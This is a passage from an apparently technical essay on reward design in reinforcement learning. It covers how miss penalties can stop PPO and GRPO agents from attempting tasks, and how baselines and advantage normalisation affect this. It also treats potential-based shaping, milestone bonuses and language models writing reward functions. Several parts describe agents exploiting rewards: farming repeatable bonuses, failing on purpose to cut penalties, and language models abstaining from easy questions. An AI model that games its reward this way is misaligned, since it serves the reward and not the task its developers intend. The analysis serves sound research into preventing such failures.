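They propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence b between 0 and 1. It receives a reward of 1 − (Y − b)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a separate reward for being correct. The developer applies the threshold only at deployment, by withholding answers whose confidence falls below it. The separate reward needs a weight above 1. Without this reward, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports b = 0.4 could raise its score by always answering wrongly and reporting b = 0.

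With a weight of 2, the share of questions the smaller model would answer at deployment rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In the running example, the equivalent is to make the agent try in every training episode and decide afterwards whether its success rate justifies the risk. That is harder in a grid world, where a designer can't easily forbid every way of waiting.

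### A test on the untrained policy

These results suggest a test that a designer can run before the first update. It assumes a reward of 1 for success.

1. Run the untrained policy for several hundred episodes with the complete shaped reward. Count an episode as a try if the agent attempts the first subgoal, and record successes and penalties.
2. Calculate D, the average total penalty in tries minus the average total penalty in other episodes.
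3. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for p, the success rate of tries.
4. Compare the two. If the whole interval lies below D, the penalty will discourage trying. If it lies above D, trying will become more likely. If it contains D, run more episodes.
5. Write simple scripts that wait, wander in a safe area or fail immediately, and compare their returns with the average return of a try. This can reveal penalty-free states that the untrained policy rarely visits.

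If 1,000 episodes of the running example include 500 tries and 4 of them succeed, the interval for p is about 0.2% to 2.0%. For GRPO, in step 4 the designer instead draws groups from the recorded episodes, normalizes the rewards as GRPO does, and averages the advantages of the tries.

| Penalty c | D | Forecast for plain policy gradient | Forecast for GRPO with groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
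| 0.001 | 0.1% | Trying increases | Trying decreases |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | Undecided | Trying decreases |
| 0.1 | 9.9% | Trying decreases | Trying decreases |

For c = 0.01, the true value of v is −0.0019, and the designer would need roughly 8,400 tries to determine its sign. For c = 0.1, 500 tries are more than enough. Step 5 shows that the agent would wait instead of trying if only misses are penalized, but would fail deliberately if each step also carries a penalty of 0.01.

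Even if the gradient on willingness starts with the wrong sign, the agent may recover by becoming skilled before it stops trying. The ratio of this starting gradient to the one on each skill gives a rough idea of the risk. In the earlier calculations with three subgoals, the agent recovered easily at a ratio of about 3 (c = 0.05), recovered after a long dip at 6 (c = 0.1) and practically stopped trying at 12 (c = 0.2). These ratios come from exact gradients in an invented task. In practice, the gradient on skill is hard to estimate without many successes.

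The test is also unproven, because no experiment described so far has used it to predict the effect of an early-termination penalty and then checked the prediction by training agents.

### Where prediction breaks down

Learning in one state affects others, which makes the failure harder to predict. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, the easy questions had a success rate above 90%, so they would have passed the 82% threshold if tested alone. They collapsed because they shared a network with the hard questions. A designer should therefore test the whole mixture of tasks, giving most weight to those where the policy is undecided, since they influence the first updates most. Even then, the sign doesn't show how long a collapse will last. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering easy questions fell within ten updates, stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000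 updates and then recovered.

Another problem is that PPO's advantages change as its critic learns. When λ = 0, each advantage depends only on the next reward and the critic's estimates. In the running example with c = 0.1 and x = 0.5, the starting state has a value of −0.046, and the state after the first subgoal has a value of −0.056. The agent visits the later state less often, so the critic may have learned the first value while still estimating the second as 0. Reaching the subgoal then has an advantage of +0.046. Once the critic has learned both values, the advantage is −0.010, although the policy hasn't changed. The test uses complete returns, so it applies best to PPO when λ is close to 1 or the critic is accurate.

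With six subgoals, p is 0.000064, so 1,000 tries will probably include no success. If none succeeds, the designer can still conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%, which is enough to forecast trouble for c = 0.1. But showing that a penalty is small enough requires successes, which occur only about once in 15,600 tries. The designer could instead start some episodes at later subgoals, estimate each q separately and multiply the results. This works only if the agent behaves the same way from those starting points as it would after reaching those subgoals itself.

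Sometimes the untrained policy never produces the required behavior. Li and Shi built a task in which a model had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the change silently failed. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions included the rule, and every method that relied on reward alone stayed at a 0% success rate. The test would predict failure for any penalty on attempts at such a task, but removing the penalty wouldn't make the agent succeed.

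## Why are policy-gradient methods so sensitive to how the reward is written?

In the running example, a penalty of 0.008 per miss leaves trying slightly better than waiting, while 0.009 makes it slightly worse. The best policy is the same in both cases, but at first one agent learns to try more often and the other learns to wait. This small difference can have a large effect because each update also changes the data for the next one.

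### Abandoned behaviour produces no evidence

PPO and GRPO learn from episodes that the current policy has just produced, then discard them. An agent that overrates attempting the task will therefore attempt it more often, and the extra failures will correct the error. But if the agent underrates attempting the task, it will do so less often and collect less and less of the evidence that could correct it.

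A bad reward can therefore also slow learning after it is removed. Suppose the penalty of 0.1 has reduced tries from 50% of episodes to 0.1%, and the designer then removes it. The gradient on willingness is now about 0.000008, compared with 0.002 at the start of training without a penalty, so the agent learns from the original reward 250 times more slowly.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) identifies sampling from the current policy as a root cause of such problems. It proves that for a single decision, a policy-gradient method finds the best action if a separate policy collects the data and the update corrects for the difference between the two policies. That separate policy must keep choosing every action, with a probability that shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. In the running example, tries decline roughly as 1/t, too fast for this guarantee to apply.

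### Where the probability goes after a mistake

A negative advantage makes the action taken less likely, but it does not show which action would have been better. For a softmax policy with a learning rate of 1, the update changes the score of the action taken by A(1 − π), where A is its advantage and π its probability. Every other action's score changes by −A times that action's own probability. When A is negative, the scores of the other actions that were already most likely rise the most.

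The table shows one update after a wrong action with an advantage of −1, for two different policies.

| Policy | Action | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly waits | Wait | 90% | 97.7% |
| | Wrong action (taken) | 8% | 1.4% |
| | Right action | 2% | 0.9% |
| Mostly right | Right action | 60% | 80.8% |
| | Wrong action (taken) | 30% | 11.0% |
| | Other action | 10% | 8.2% |

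The probability that the first agent takes the right action falls by more than half, even though the agent didn't take that action and has no evidence against it. The action's score rises slightly, but the score for waiting rises far more, and the probabilities have to add up to 1. For the second agent, the same mistake makes the right action much more likely. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on what the agent would otherwise do.

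### Baselines and early commitment

The choice of baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, but it changes the individual updates. If the baseline is too low, almost every action looks better than expected, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happened to do first. If it is too high, almost every action looks worse, and the agent keeps switching between actions. Chung and colleagues call the first behaviour committal and the second non-committal.

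The choice of baseline can change which action an agent learns to take, even when the variance of the gradient stays the same. In one experiment, an agent chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started with a 0.6% chance of choosing the best one. It learned by natural policy gradient, which in this setting divides each update by the probability of the action taken. With the higher of two baselines that give the gradient exactly the same variance, all 15 runs reached the best action. With the lower one, some runs settled on the action worth 0.7. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also settled there, even though designers usually choose a baseline to reduce variance.

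Chung and colleagues found a similar effect in a grid of four rooms, where the best goal was in the room furthest from the start and two lesser goals were on the way. With the lowest baseline, agents got stuck on policies that reached no goal within the time limit. The rewards contained no penalties, and the program calculated the action values exactly, so an inaccurate critic didn't cause the failure. Early commitment alone can therefore produce behavior that looks like the inaction trap.

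This is one reason even a constant added to the reward can matter in practice. If PPO's critic starts near 0 and the designer adds a bonus of 1 to every episode, the baseline is about 1 too low until the critic learns the bonus, and in the meantime the agent may commit to whatever it did first. A penalty of 1 for every episode makes the baseline too high, so the agent commits later.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) explains that an agent eventually samples every action if the probability of choosing anything other than the favoured action falls no faster than 1/t, but may never choose another action again if it falls faster. Natural policy gradient without a baseline can reduce this probability too quickly. Using the policy's true value as the baseline prevents this, because the advantage of the favoured action approaches zero as the policy concentrates on it.

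This guarantees that the agent eventually reaches the best policy, but it can take a very long time. In one simulation with very noisy rewards, an agent that started with an 88% preference for the second-best of 20 actions needed about 8 million updates to lose that preference. For tasks with several states, the guarantee also assumes that training can start in any state, as does the earlier proof by Mei and colleagues. In the running example with c = 0.1 and one episode per update, the agent makes only about 24 tries between update 1,200 and update 11,000, and at its starting skill it has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in those tries.

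### Normalisation can make a small penalty large

When an agent gives up, making the penalty c smaller doesn't help in GRPO groups without a success, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels c. In the earlier calculation, the four waits therefore got advantages of +1 and the four misses got −1, whatever the penalty. Without the division, the advantages would be +c/2 and −c/2, so a penalty one-tenth the size would have one-tenth the effect.

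Dividing by the group's standard deviation also makes the advantage of each miss more negative as tries become rarer. If k of the G attempts in a group are misses and the rest are waits, each miss gets an advantage of −√((G − k)/k). In a group of eight, this is −1 with four misses and −2.6 with one.

PPO has no groups, but many implementations normalise advantages over a whole batch, which is safer if the batch is large enough to contain a success. Suppose the penalty c is only 0.001, so that trying is better than waiting by 0.007 on average. If a batch has 200 episodes and the policy tries in half of them, about 45% of batches contain no success. In those batches, normalisation turns the penalty into an advantage difference of 2 in favour of waiting. In a batch with one success, the standard deviation is about 0.07, and trying is ahead by only 0.13. Averaged over many batches, the updates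 favour waiting, although the reward favours trying. With 2,000 episodes, nearly every batch contains a success, and the average update favours trying.

Normalisation can also remove a useful signal. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models only on wrong answers, each with a reward of −1. Their training library's normalisation would have subtracted the mean, also −1, leaving every reward at zero and no signal to learn from, so they switched it off.

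### Why Q-learning can benefit from the same penalty

Q-learning stores a separate value estimate for each action, so a bad result for one action doesn't have to change the others. Suppose each subgoal in the running example has five actions, one of which is always right, and the agent can see which subgoal comes next. All estimates start at 0, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random.

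A penalty of 0.1 per miss nearly stopped the policy-gradient agent from trying, but it helps an agent that estimates the value of each action separately. Each miss lowers the estimate for one wrong action below 0. The estimate for the right action stays at 0, the same as for waiting, so this agent keeps trying the right action about as often as it waits. There are 12 wrong actions in total, so it succeeds by its 13th try. Without the penalty, misses leave every estimate at 0, and it needs 125 tries on average.

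This advantage disappears if the right action is sometimes penalized too, because its estimate then also falls below the estimate for waiting. The same can happen if a neural network produces the estimates, since lowering one may lower others. In Deep Sea, where every step along the correct path is penalized, DQN failed on the larger grids.

A penalty on every step helps value-based methods more reliably than policy-gradient methods. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a penalty has the same effect as starting with higher value estimates. In a task that never ends early, subtracting 0.5 from every reward lowers every true value by 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 50 for γ = 0.99. Estimates that start near 0 are then far too high and stay too high for untried actions, as they probably did for DQN in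 the extended MountainCar valley.

Sun and colleagues ran each method ten times with DQN on MountainCar and four MiniGrid tasks, and found that subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved learning. They also tested random network distillation, an exploration bonus based on how badly a network predicts the output of another, fixed network. The usual positive bonus made DQN worse, because a positive reward makes familiar actions look better than untried ones. The bonus helped when it was shifted to be always negative. In MysteryPath, by contrast, positive exploration bonuses enabled PPO to learn.

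Sun and colleagues give no theoretical rule for choosing the size of the shift, and their results concern a uniform penalty at every step, not a penalty for early termination. As the calculations for failing fast suggest, a value-based agent could also learn to end an episode deliberately if that minimized its total penalty.

### Learning from mistakes alone

Zhu and colleagues found that training only on failures can improve a policy, so negative advantages are not always harmful. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems with eight attempts per problem. One version learned only from wrong answers and another only from right ones. For test problems from MATH and from AIME 2025, a harder set, the table shows the share solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

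| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Training on wrong answers alone did about as well as PPO and GRPO on single attempts at MATH, and it preserved the variety in the model's answers that makes repeated attempts useful. The differences on AIME are weaker evidence because the test has only 30 problems.

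The probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to 1, so making wrong answers less likely is the same as making right answers more likely. With unlimited data, learning only from wrong answers would have the same gradient as learning only from right ones. The two differ in their baseline. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, learning only from wrong answers amounts to a baseline of 1, and learning only from right answers amounts to a baseline of 0. The low baseline made the model commit early, as Chung and colleagues' results would suggest. Its entropy dropped quickly, while the entropy of the model trained on wrong answers stayed close to where it began.

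In the running example, the penalty does change the expected gradient, because the agent can avoid it by waiting. The mathematics model had no such option, since any response without the right answer incurred a penalty of 1. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, a model that could abstain without penalty stopped answering even easy questions within ten updates.

The mathematics model could also already solve 63% of the MATH test problems in one attempt and 88% within eight before this training, so it was probably closer to the second policy in the earlier table than to the first. Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to knowledge the model already had. Its mistakes may also have been more informative. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites Hamdan and Yuret's finding that near misses are much more useful for training than random wrong answers. In the running example, about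 800 of every 992 misses happen at the first subgoal, so few of them are near misses.

Even under these favourable conditions, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone. A version that also trained on right answers, at a tenth of the weight, avoided this decline. It solved 76.6% of MATH problems in one attempt and 96.7% within 256 attempts. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning, so a weaker model might not benefit.

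### Giving failures less weight

Other researchers have had success with the opposite adjustment. *HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) proposes Hysteretic Policy Optimization, a version of GRPO that multiplies negative advantages by a weight α between 0 and 1. It also drops the division by the standard deviation and no longer divides each answer's loss by that answer's length. An adaptive version sets α to the ratio of positive to negative advantages in the batch, kept between 0.4 and 1.

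They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to diagnose faults in 5G networks, where it rarely succeeded at first.

| Method | Final reward | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |
| α = 1 | 0.72 | 696 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.82 | 715 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.76 | 471 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.77 | 225 |
| α = 0 | 0.71 | 16 |
| Adaptive α | 0.84 | 686 |

With full weight on failures (α = 1), the other changes to GRPO made no difference to the reward, so the improvement depends on that weight. Ignoring failures completely was just as bad and reduced the answers to short guesses.

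The benefit was less consistent on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. On the harder version, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.54 after 200 steps with adaptive α and 0.40 with GRPO, but both scored 0.58 after 1,000 steps. With a 7-billion-parameter model, adaptive α kept a lead of 0.07. This suggests that the weight sometimes speeds up early learning without improving the final result.

Sana and colleagues argue that failures dominate the update when success is rare. At a success rate of 0.8% and with groups of eight, negative advantages are about seven times as common as positive ones, but each is smaller. With one success among eight attempts, the success has an advantage of +0.875 and the seven failures have −0.125 each, so the positive and negative totals are already equal in size. Reducing the weight of failures therefore shifts the update towards success, much as lowering the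 baseline would. In this group, multiplying the failures' advantages by α = 0.6 is equivalent to lowering the baseline from 0.125 to about 0.08, apart from a small change of scale.

This may explain why the two groups of researchers recommend opposite adjustments. The weighted method of Zhu and colleagues amounts to a baseline of 0.91, which slows commitment in a model that already succeeds often. Hysteretic Policy Optimization lowers the baseline so that a model that rarely succeeds can learn more from each success. But no experiment has compared the two adjustments at different starting success rates.

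Hysteretic weighting, which multiplies negative advantages by α, wouldn't fix the inaction trap, because waiting gets a positive advantage in a group without successes. If a group has four waits and four misses, and the policy is equally likely to wait or try, the push towards waiting shrinks only to (1 + α)/2 of its original size, or 70% for α = 0.4. The adaptive version sets α to 1 when positive and negative advantages are equally common, so it wouldn't reduce the push at all if the rest of the batch had the same mix. Sana and colleagues tested only rewards of 0 and 1, without penalties.

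### Tuning a reward by trial and error

A designer who tunes a penalty by training an agent and inspecting the result is also fitting the penalty to the rest of the training set-up. In the examples above, a penalty of 0.001 is harmless in PPO batches of 2,000 episodes but not in batches of 200, and a penalty of 0.1 helps Q-learning but can stop a policy-gradient agent from learning. A value that worked once may therefore fail when the algorithm or batch size changes, even on the same task.

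The training reward alone is also a poor guide to whether an adjustment worked. The guide *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and a reward that took five versions of a search agent to debug. Both examples come from one practitioner's experience.

The right reward can also change during training, as the policy changes. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) proposes a method in which an expert repeatedly redesigns the reward to suit the learner's current policy. One test task requires the agent to pick up a key before going to a goal. The method needs an expert who already knows the best policy, and a designer facing a new task usually has no such expert.

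## Do rewards for progress through the subgoals prevent the failure?

A designer who wants to keep a penalty can add rewards for partial success, such as a bonus for picking up the key. These can make attempting the task worthwhile before the agent has ever completed it, but only if the agent keeps them when an attempt fails. The best-known method subtracts them at the end of the episode, which preserves the original objective but means the penalty still discourages attempts.

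### Potential-based shaping

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) give each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that is typically higher the closer the state is to the goal. They then add this term to the reward for each step from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back. Without discounting, an agent that picks up the key, drops it and picks it up again gains no more than one that picks it up once. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

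[γΦ(s₀₊₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain in the sum. The first potential, Φ(s₀), doesn't depend on what the agent does. The last one does, because different policies end their episodes in different states. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) therefore shows that the best policy can change unless the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. When it is zero there, shaping lowers every return from a given starting state by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is best.

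The condition applies whether the episode ends in success, a fatal mistake, or a time limit that is part of the task. If an episode is truncated and the critic bootstraps from the last state, the designer should leave that state's potential unchanged, because the critic's estimate already has it subtracted.

### Why the penalty keeps its effect

In the running example, suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.5 after the first subgoal, 0.8 after the second and 0 at the end. An agent that reaches the first subgoal and misses the second gains 0.5, then loses it and incurs the penalty of 0.1, so its return is −0.1, the same as without shaping. The expected return of trying stays at −0.0912 whatever potential the designer chooses.

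The same holds mid-episode. The shaped return from any state s is the original return minus Φ(s), whichever action the agent takes. Shaping therefore acts as a baseline in a policy gradient that uses complete returns, and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. GRPO with one reward per episode gains nothing because, as Hu and colleagues point out, setting the final potential to zero would give every attempt in an all-fail group the same reward.

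Shaping can still help a method that relies on a critic. Suppose PPO uses λ = 0 and its critic starts at 0 everywhere. Reaching the first subgoal then gives an advantage of +0.5 and missing it gives −0.1. Trying has an average advantage of 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = +0.02, compared with 0 for waiting, so the agent starts to try more often. As training continues, the critic's estimate for the state after the first subgoal gradually falls to its true value under the shaped reward, −0.556, and the estimated return of trying falls to −0.0912. With λ = 1, the critic's initial error does not inflate the estimated return of trying.

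Potential-based shaping gives the critic a better initial value estimate. Wiewiora (2003) proved this for Q-learning in *Potential-based shaping and Q-value initialization are equivalent*. This help is temporary, but it may last long enough for the agent to learn the task.

### Subgoals without a reward

An experiment with several cooperating agents shows how much this kind of help can matter. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) study tasks in which the agents must make certain transitions to succeed but get no reward for them. They define a bottleneck as a smallest set of transitions that separates the starting states from the goal. A bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its transitions earns more than the base reward, which is usually zero. The first two subgoals of the running example fit this definition, with or without a penalty for misses.

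The test environment is a grid world with coloured laser beams. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. Each collected gem and each agent that reaches an exit adds 1 to the reward. A death subtracts 1 and ends the episode, so the early-termination penalty is as large as the reward for reaching an exit.

On a map with four agents and three lasers, five methods failed to learn the task, including two designed to discover subgoals themselves. Those two succeeded once the zero-incentive dynamics were removed. On a second map, Molinghen and Lenaerts used potential-based shaping to reward the team the first time each agent crossed each laser, and the agents learned a good policy much faster. Delaying these rewards by one to four steps did not change their number, but the agents learned less well the longer the delay.

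The agents in this second experiment learned action values with value decomposition networks, so the result fits the argument that potential-based shaping works through value estimates. It doesn't show that the same shaping would help PPO with a high λ, or GRPO. Molinghen and Lenaerts varied the rewards for crossing but not the penalty for dying. Their agents could avoid that penalty by staying away from the lasers, so it may have contributed to the failures on the first map.

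Counting rewards is a poor way to judge how hard such tasks are. In a small grid world, Molinghen and Lenaerts removed up to four unrewarded transitions, which increased the share of transitions with a reward. An agent moving at random then reached the exit less often, because some of the removed transitions had helped it get there.

### Bonuses that the agent keeps

A milestone bonus is a positive reward that the agent gets the first time it reaches a subgoal and keeps even if it fails later. Without discounting, a bonus of b per subgoal is the same as potential-based shaping with a potential of b times the number of subgoals reached, except that the potential doesn't return to zero at the end.

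In the running example, a try reaches 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 = 0.248 subgoals on average. With bonuses, the expected return of trying becomes

v = −0.0912 + 0.248b

This is positive if b is greater than about 0.37. Three such bonuses add up to 1.1, slightly more than the reward for success. If the penalty is 1 instead of 0.1, each bonus must be about 4, and the task's own reward becomes a small part of the total.

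For longer tasks, adding bonuses works much better than reducing the penalty. Going from three subgoals to six raises the bonus needed only from 0.37 to 0.40, while the largest harmless penalty without bonuses shrinks more than a hundredfold. The bonus needed hardly changes because the agent gets its first bonus after completing one subgoal, however many more follow. For very long tasks, the bonus needed approaches c(1 − q)/q.

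A smaller bonus can also prevent the failure, because it helps the agent learn the subgoals. With b = 0.1, trying still has a negative expected return at first (−0.066), but the gradient on the first skill is nearly four times as large as without the bonus. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculations, the share of episodes in which the agent tries falls to about one in three after roughly 80 updates, then rises. Without a bonus, it fell to one in 45.

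The designer also has to decide how to divide the bonuses. A single bonus of 0.46 for the first subgoal is enough to make trying better than not trying. But if the agent can stop safely after that subgoal, continuing has an expected return of −0.056, so the agent learns to pick up the key and stop. Equal bonuses of 0.37 each raise the expected return of continuing to +0.033.

### Keeping the final potential on purpose

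Hu and colleagues deliberately break the terminal condition in their training of language models on long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a data warehouse from damaged files. They generate each task from a known correct solution, so a program can grade the intermediate steps. The resulting score, Φ, runs from 0 to 1. A step gets no more credit than the weakest of the steps it depends on, and destroying finished work lowers the score. The total reward for an attempt is

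R = (1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25·Φ(final state)

With rewards for subgoals, attempts that fail at different points get different rewards, so a group can produce a gradient even when every attempt fails. In one group of eight, two attempts submitted incomplete work, five reached the length limit, and one finished the work but did not submit it. All eight would have scored 0 under the original reward.

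A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so no failure can earn more than a success. A policy that succeeds less often can still earn a higher average shaped reward if its failures get much further. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen only if the two success rates differ by less than λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the weight of the progress score (unrelated to PPO's λ). With a weight of 0.25, the limit is 20 percentage points. In the running example, that weight adds only 0.083 per subgoal. The weight would have to be 1.1 for trying to earn more than not trying from the start, which would raise the limit to 52 points. Using large bonuses to offset a penalty therefore removes some of the protection for the original objective.

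In an ablation, Hu and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters and tested it on 18 tasks, with five attempts at each.

| Training reward | Average score | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 6% |
| Final success only | 0.25 | 6% |
| Success and change in Φ at each turn | 0.29 | 11% |
| Success and Φ itself at each turn | 0.29 | 6% |

The difference between 6% and 11% is a single task, so this is weak evidence for the method. In the last row, the model receives the score itself as a reward at every turn, so it is rewarded repeatedly for the same progress. Its attempts became longer and more often ran out of space before submission. That version also gave earlier actions no credit for later progress, so the repeated reward may not be the only cause. None of these rewards includes a penalty for mistakes.

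Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, also use a potential that isn't zero at the end. A language model divides a task into K ordered stages and assigns every state to one of them. The potential at step t in stage k is

Φ = −(t/T)·(1/k)

where T is the time limit. It falls as time passes and rises when the agent reaches a later stage. Gu and colleagues state that the shaping preserves the best policy, but the guarantee doesn't apply here. By their own telescoping proof, a successful episode of length L receives a total of −γ^L·(L/T)·(1/K), so the shaping adds a preference for shorter successes.

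The formula also penalizes waiting. With γ = 0.99 and T = 100, an agent that stays in the first stage until the time limit receives −0.37, while one that reaches the last of four stages receives −0.09. In the running example, this penalty would remove the penalty-free state but create an incentive to fail quickly. An agent that ended the episode with a mistake after 10 steps in the first stage would receive only −0.09 from the shaping, compared with −0.37 for waiting until the time limit.

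The agents of Gu and colleagues couldn't exploit this, because only reaching the goal ended an episode early. Gu and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for falling off the cliff from CliffWalking, one of their tasks. They trained offline, on 1,000 recorded episodes per task, with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a method that learns from fixed data. Shaping raised success from 17% to 55% on the larger of two continuous mazes, and from 24% to 68% on the smaller one. About half of the recorded episodes in these mazes were successful. An offline agent can't lose access to those successes by trying less often, so the results are little evidence of how shaping would affect a policy-gradient agent, which must find its own.

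### Bonuses that the agent can collect repeatedly

Positive rewards can cause a different failure, which Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) call reward flooding in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They had a language model write shaping rewards for DoorKey on an 8 × 8 grid. One of the rewards gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps forward earned as much as the highest possible reward for reaching the goal. The agent therefore learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes.

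Another of these rewards gave 0.2 for getting the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Holding the key for 25 steps therefore earned as much as opening the door. The per-step bonus also creates a termination bias towards long episodes.

Designers can keep the agent from gaining extra reward by repeating a subgoal. They can record which subgoals it has reached and reward each only once, or use a potential, so that the agent loses as much reward by undoing progress as it gained by making it. They still have to reward the right behaviour. In MysteryPath, even a tiny bonus for returning to familiar squares made success rarer.

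### Language models that write and revise bonuses

Wang and colleagues treat the writing of shaping rewards as a debugging problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward function in Python, using information such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. PPO trains an agent with it for 500 episodes, and a program then looks for two signs of trouble:

- If the average shaped return is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the agent may be collecting bonuses without completing the task.
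- If both are below 0.1, the bonuses may be too weak.

The language model receives its old code, the results and any warnings, and writes a new version. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes with the final version. The table shows success over the last 100 episodes, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Task | No shaping | First draft | After revision | Written by hand |
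|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Progress rewards made the larger DoorKey learnable. Agents without shaping reached only 4.7% success after 4,500 episodes, the most that the revised method could use, so extra training can't explain the improvement. On LavaGap and FourRooms, which have few subgoals to reward, every form of shaping did worse on average than no shaping. A poor first draft even reduced success on the small DoorKey, which PPO can solve without shaping.

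The tasks' own rewards contain no penalties, so the agents without shaping failed because they had no signal to learn from. The study is good evidence that bonuses can supply a missing signal, but it doesn't test whether they can outweigh a misleading signal from penalties.

In one DoorKey run, the success rate in short training runs rose from 29% to 67% and then 78% over successive versions of the reward, and the final agent reached 99%. The first version included a penalty late in the episode if the agent hadn't reached the goal. The final version replaced it with a penalty for going 60 steps without moving, which discourages waiting but not attempts.

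### How much the revisions contributed

Wang and colleagues trained agents with every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds to find out why results differed so much between runs. On the larger DoorKey, the choice of function accounted for 96% of the variance in success (95% interval 66% to 100%) and the seed for practically none, so a bad result was usually due to the reward function. On KeyCorridor, the function accounted for about 50%, but the interval ran from 0% to 90%, which is too wide to support the same conclusion.

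The warnings about the current run may not be what improved the functions, because the revised method also gave the language model a fixed list of common mistakes, such as bonuses at every step. Wang and colleagues removed the warnings and the list in turn, and also tried choosing the best of three independent drafts without revision.

| Method | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results, list of mistakes and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
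| Results and list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Best of three drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% |

The list of mistakes made a large difference on KeyCorridor. The additional benefit of the warnings was too small to distinguish from chance on either task, and so was the advantage of revision over choosing the best draft.

In a stricter comparison, the language model had the list and a complete description of the programming interface from the start. The table compares the first draft with the revised version for three language models.

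| Model | DoorKey, first draft | DoorKey, revised | KeyCorridor, first draft | KeyCorridor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, a simple search that drafted two functions and revised them without warnings also averaged higher than Haiku's revisions, reaching 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Better instructions and a stronger model explain much of the apparent effect of revision.

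The 86.7% for KeyCorridor is also less reliable than it looks. Wang and colleagues reran the method with its default settings for other tests, using up to five seeds each time, and average success ranged from 35% to 71%. In one of these tests, success rose from 71% to 100% when they removed the warning about collecting bonuses. With only three seeds, this could be chance, but they suspect that the warning raised false alarms, which led the language model to spoil a working reward.

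The program would also misdiagnose the inaction trap based on the two warning signs. An agent that has stopped trying has a success rate and an average return near zero, so the program would report that the bonuses are too weak. Larger bonuses might help, but the results given to the language model would not point to the penalty as the cause unless they also included the share of episodes with a real attempt.

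## Do formal task specifications prevent it?

A designer can write the task as a logical formula and let a program derive the reward from it, instead of guessing which bonuses will help. The program tracks the agent's progress and rewards each subgoal only once. But the formula doesn't set the penalty for failure, so the designer can easily bring the penalty problem back.

### From a sentence to a reward machine

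Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how true-or-false statements, such as "the agent has the key", change over time. It extends ordinary logic with operators such as "until" (U), "eventually" (◇) and "always" (□). The task "key, then door, then goal, never lava" becomes

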